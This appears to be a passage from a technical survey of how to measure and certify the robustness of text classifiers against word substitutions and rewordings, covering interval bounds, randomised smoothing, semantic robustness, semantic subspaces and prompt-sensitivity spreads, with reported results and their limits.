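The sentence "you 've seen them a million times ." has 2,951 versions with up to three typos that hit a neighbouring key. Huang and colleagues can check versions one by one at this scale, which lets them compare several kinds of accuracy. The share of texts proved safe by interval bounds is never higher than the share that passes the exhaustive check, which is never higher than accuracy under an attack. They report that training for verification greatly raised the proved share with little change in ordinary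 accuracy, though their networks were shallow.

Depth is a serious obstacle because intervals do not record that two values depend on the same input, and the resulting errors build up from layer to layer. For example, if $x$ is between 0 and 1, then $x-x$ is always 0, but interval arithmetic puts it between −1 and 1. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the bounds grow exponentially with depth and gives no usable result for BERT. Casadio and colleagues put the practical limit at about ten layers.

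### Voting over random replacements

Randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to images, has a text counterpart that works with deeper networks. The text version makes many copies of a text, replaces each word in each copy with a random choice from that word's list of substitutes, and takes the classifier's majority prediction across the copies.

When an attacker swaps one word for another, the random choices come from the new word's list instead of the original word's. Suppose the two lists are equally long and share 90% of their members. One can then pair the random choices so that they differ in only 10% of copies. Three swapped words affect at most $1-0.9^3$, or 27.1%, of the copies. With two classes, the swaps cannot change the prediction if the winning class had more than 77.1% of the votes. If the lists shared only half their members, three swaps could affect 87.5% of the copies,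 so even a unanimous vote would not guarantee that the prediction stays the same.

The method therefore favours long lists with a lot of overlap, which tend to include words barely related to the original. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks* describes this problem in SAFER, an early method of this kind. SAFER's noise links many unrelated words, and accuracy on unaltered texts fell from 96% to 82% while robustness improved somewhat. The paper's own method, CISS, smooths the network's inner representations instead. Its reported certified robustness against word replacements is 90.58% on Yelp and 76.45% on IMDB, 6.8% and 7.2% ahead of the runner-up.

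According to the overview by Casadio and colleagues, most interval-bound studies used networks with about 100,000 parameters, while researchers have applied smoothing to networks with up to about a billion. However, smoothing gives only a probabilistic guarantee. The settings Casadio and colleagues list allow error probabilities of 0.1% to 5%, higher than the 0.01% they call typical.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) adds that interval-bound methods do not apply to models that read characters or word fragments, and that a method that works with any model avoids this limitation. The claim about characters is too broad, since Huang and colleagues certified character-level classifiers with interval bounds. Word fragments are harder because a synonym may split into a different number of tokens than the original word, which shifts the position of every later token.

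### What a list cannot judge

The value of a certificate over a substitution set depends on the lists of allowed substitutions. Casadio and colleagues point out that in SNLI, changing "good" to "best" can alter whether one sentence follows from another. A list that suits film reviews may therefore be wrong for a task with stricter logic. Changes that are harmless one at a time may also add up. Replacing "best" with "better" weakens a review's praise slightly, but after twenty such replacements it may no longer be clear that the reviewer liked the film, and the classifier must still label the review as praise to pass.

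Lists also exclude every change of structure. A classifier can be right about all $10^{31}$ versions of a review and still misclassify a short paraphrase of it. Researchers have made some progress with other kinds of edit. Casadio and colleagues describe work by Welbl and colleagues that verifies that a model does not become more confident as words are deleted from its input. This is a useful complement to tests that a model's answer stays the same, because a model that ignores its input passes those tests.

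### Rules that may change the right answer

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska propose semantic robustness, a measure that allows the answer to change. They start with a task $T$, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews, and a linguistic rule $R$ that turns a text $s$ into a set of other texts. An oracle, an idealised judge that is always right, must accept each new text as belonging to the task. A sentiment oracle would accept "the movie was not good" and reject a recipe.

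The model is semantically robust for this rule and text if

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim R(s,T)}[\,p'\,]\ \ge\ p-\tau,$$

where $p$ is its performance on the task, $p'$ its performance on the texts that the rule generates, and τ a small tolerance. On their scale, 0 stands for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. If the scale is linear, 90% accuracy on a two-class task is a $p$ of 0.8, and a tolerance of 0.1 requires 85% accuracy on the new texts. The definition extends to a whole task if the condition holds for every text in a test set.

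Their main example is shallow negation, which reverses a review's sentiment without nesting one negation inside another. It can turn "the movie was good" into "a bad film", for which the correct answer is "criticism". With a ball or a substitution list, that answer would count as an error. The definition can still reproduce a substitution list, since a rule may replace words with their neighbours.

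They tested small networks on texts built from templates. The texts covered negation, mixed sentiment (such as a bad plot in a good film) and sarcasm (such as a request to throw the film into the ocean). The second figure in each pair is the accuracy after extra training on examples of the phenomenon.

| Network | Ordinary test | Negation | Mixed sentiment | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 90% | 40 / 41% | 47 / 49% | 51 / 53% |
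| Convolutional | 91% | 40 / 42% | 50 / 53% | 47 / 47% |
| LSTM (reads words in order) | 91% | 48 / 64% | 51 / 64% | 56 / 48% |
| Self-attention | 90% | 48 / 60% | 55 / 56% | 52 / 62% |
| BERT, no extra training | 90% | 79% | 70% | 84–85% |

All five kinds of network do equally well on the ordinary test, so accuracy alone would not show the difference that this measure finds. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska suspect that BERT's advantage comes mostly from its training on large amounts of text. A much deeper LSTM without that training also reached 90% on the ordinary test but only 58% on negation.

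Extra training on the new examples had no effect at 500 repetitions, helped some of the networks at 750, and made them worse at 1,000 or more.

The scores depend a good deal on who wrote the test. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska also used sentences that Barnes and colleagues had collected for the same phenomena. Fully connected networks got 40% of the template negations right but 63% of the collected ones. On mixed sentiment, the two tests would lead to different conclusions about training these networks with interval bounds, which lowered their accuracy on the templates from 47% to below 30% but raised it slightly on the collected sentences, from 70% to 71–72%.

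Some of the templates also have debatable labels. One generates sentences such as "This horror movie is not extremely bad" and labels them positive. Many readers would disagree, so a network that classifies the sentence as negative is not clearly wrong.

The definition uses an average, so a model can pass while failing on a few texts. An average is reasonable for describing how well a model handles negation, but not how well it resists an attacker, who needs only one failure.

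### Regions drawn around real rewordings

Casadio and colleagues keep the geometric approach but base the region on real sentences. They make several altered versions of a sentence. For "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?", they repeat or drop a word, change the tense, or insert "not". They turn each version into a vector, rotate the space so that the axes follow the directions in which sentences vary most, and enclose the vectors in the smallest box that holds them. They call this box a semantic subspace and intend it to narrow the embedding gap.

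The next table compares these boxes with the wider cubes described earlier, for the robot questions and the medical queries. "Proved" is the share of regions on which a verifier could show that the classifier always gives the intended answer. "Inside" is the share of altered sentences that fall in any of the regions, proved or not.

| Regions | Robot: proved | Robot: inside | Medical: proved | Medical: inside |
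|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 1.79% | 38.47% | 37.96% | 28.49% |
| Boxes around rewordings | 11.69% | 47.67% | 61.57% | 28.74% |
| Same boxes, network trained on them | 45.12% | 47.67% | 82.24% | 28.74% |

For the robot questions, the boxes have about the same average volume as the cubes, so their shape must account for most of the improvement. The medical boxes have 200 times the volume of the cubes but contain only 28 more of the 11,209 altered sentences. Size alone also achieved little in another test. A single box around all the robot questions, shrunk to exclude other sentences, contained 51% of the altered versions, but the verifier could never prove anything about it.

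The figures for sentences inside the robot boxes are probably somewhat too high, because some of the altered sentences in the test come from the same procedures that produced the boxes. A short question has few possible negations or changes of tense, so some of the supposedly unseen sentences may well have been used to build the boxes.

Training used adversarial examples from within the boxes and lowered ordinary accuracy by about one percentage point. Merely adding rewordings to the training data did not help, and for the medical queries it reduced the proved share from 61.57% to 38.22%. Casadio and colleagues conclude that the training works because it uses knowledge of the rewordings, but training on plain cubes did nearly as well in most of their comparisons. On the robot boxes in the table, it reached 41.93%, against 45.12% for training on the boxes. The main exception was the medical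 boxes in the table, where training on cubes reached only 66.22%.

The share of boxes where a network is proved reliable also depends on the verifier. For the same network and the same set of medical boxes, four verifiers proved 88.41%, 82.24%, 57.36% and 29.10%. Even the highest figure is only a lower limit on the share of boxes where the network is reliable. Published figures from different verifiers are therefore not comparable.

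Casadio and colleagues also measure the embedding error, the share of boxes that contain at least one sentence from another class. In a later experiment with rewordings from the language model Vicuna, at most 3 of the 3,400 boxes for the robot questions contained such a sentence, and none of the 989 medical boxes did. The errors were borderline cases, such as "You a chump", which may or may not count as a question about being human. For the best network, the verified boxes contained 21.65% of the altered robot questions and 70.6% of the altered medical queries.

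The guarantee covers only the small classifier that receives the sentence's vector. The language model that produces the vector remains unverified, and if it maps a new rewording outside every box, the guarantee doesn't apply to it. Verifying the whole system is not yet feasible. Casadio and colleagues put the limit of the best verifiers at tens of millions of parameters, and BERT has about 110 million. They suggest placing a small verified filter in front of a large model to catch questions that need a controlled answer.

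### The spread over equivalent prompts

For large language models, a cruder measure needs no access to the model's inner workings. The tester writes several prompts that ask for the same thing, runs the same set of questions with each, and reports the spread

$$\max_{q\in Q} a(q)-\min_{q\in Q} a(q),$$

where $Q$ is the set of prompts and $a(q)$ the accuracy with prompt $q$. If five wordings give 62%, 70%, 71%, 73% and 74%, the spread is 12 points.

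In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts, such as separators and spacing, and found accuracy differences of up to 76 points for a version of Llama 2. How well a format worked for one model was a poor predictor of how well it worked for another. The 76-point figure is an extreme case from models that are now several generations old, so it is weak evidence for the size of the effect today. The token-split tests by Zheng and colleagues and by Ghosh and Jyothi take the same approach with newer models, and their results also varied widely from model to model.

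The spread between the best and worst prompts is easy to misread because it grows with the number of prompts and partly reflects chance. If ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 70% and each is tested on a different random sample of 100 questions, the best and worst results will typically be about 14 points apart. Using the same questions for every prompt removes much of this noise, but not the randomness in the model's answers. When Casadio and colleagues tried Vicuna as a filter for robot questions, the same prompt could produce different answers on different runs. A fair test therefore repeats each prompt and compares the spread between prompts with the spread between repeats.

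A model's answers can also be unstable even when the spread is small. A model may score 70% with each of two prompts but fail on entirely different questions, so that it answers only 40% of the questions correctly with both. Counting only the questions that the model gets right with every prompt avoids this problem. This measure is similar to the score for substitution sets, but it varies whole prompts instead of words.

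### Who decides that two texts mean the same?

All these measures need some way to decide which variants of a text are acceptable. Substitution sets rely on a table of word vectors and a language model, semantic robustness relies on whoever wrote the templates, and prompt-based measures rely on whoever wrote the prompts. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska accept that in practice people have to stand in for the oracle.

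People do not always agree, though. Casadio and colleagues asked two annotators to compare 290 altered sentences with the originals. Each thought most alterations kept the right label, but they often disagreed about which ones. Their agreement on labels was only 0.29, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They agreed more on whether the meaning was the same. Both judged one rewording close in meaning but said its label had changed. The original question was whether having emotions would "make you a computer or an actual human". The rewording referred to "it" instead of "you", so the question was no longer about the chatbot.

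This kind of disagreement limits what a score can mean. The annotators judged that 20% and 24% of Vicuna's rewordings of sentences from the robot data had the wrong label. A perfect classifier would lose about that many points on such a test. It would do even worse on boxes, because a box fails if even one of its rewordings has the wrong label. With five rewordings per sentence, each with an independent 20% chance of being wrong, about two boxes in three would contain at least one wrong rewording. This may partly explain why the verifier proved so few of the robot boxes.

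Casadio and colleagues tried to filter out bad rewordings automatically by keeping only those whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.6 to the original. The proved share rose from 15.92% to 21.89% for the robot questions and from 70.61% to 73.47% for the medical queries. But the filter relies on the embeddings whose faults it is supposed to correct, and it is lenient. With the smallest encoder, it kept over 99% of the word-level alterations of the robot questions, including the ungrammatical ones. A better safeguard is to have people check a sample of the texts and to publish their level of agreement.

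### Can scores from different tasks be compared?

One objection to measures built from sets of texts is that each task has its own set, so 75% on film reviews and 75% on SNLI do not describe equal robustness. Even on one task, the result depends on how many options are listed for each word. For a text of 33 words, nine options per word give about 270 million times as many versions as five do, and a classifier that is safe on the shorter lists may fail on the longer ones.

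The objection is correct, but it applies to images too. Researchers commonly use an ε of 0.3 for handwritten digits and about 0.03 for small colour photographs, and they don't treat equal robust accuracies on the two as equivalent. A shared ε still allows a fair comparison of networks on one collection of images, and a published, fixed set of texts does the same for language models.

Dividing accuracy on altered texts by ordinary accuracy makes tasks look more comparable, but the ratio measures only how much of its accuracy a model keeps. A model that falls from 90% to 72% keeps 80% of its accuracy, and one that falls from 60% to 54% keeps 90%. The second is more stable, but the first still gives more right answers on the altered texts.

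### The measures against the four premises

The table compares these measures with the embedding ball. The premises are that (1) data lie near a manifold, (2) small steps don't change the right answer, (3) distance increases with how much a change matters, and (4) every point tested is a possible input.

| Measure | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | Premise 3 | Premise 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding ball | offered as a justification | only at small radii | fails for opposites | fails for typed text |
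| Substitution sets | not needed | assumed, through the lists | not needed once the lists exist | holds |
| Semantic robustness | not needed | not needed, since the rule supplies the new answer | not needed | holds |
| Semantic subspaces | not needed | assumed, and partly checked by embedding error | needed, in that similar sentences must lie close together | fails for most points in a box |
| Spread over prompts | not needed | assumed by the author of the prompts | not needed | holds |

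For substitution sets, the score concerns only the listed texts, even though the box used in a proof also contains other vectors. Semantic subspaces are the only alternative in the table whose box is also meant to cover rewordings that nobody has written down, so they are the only one that still depends on the geometry of the embedding space.
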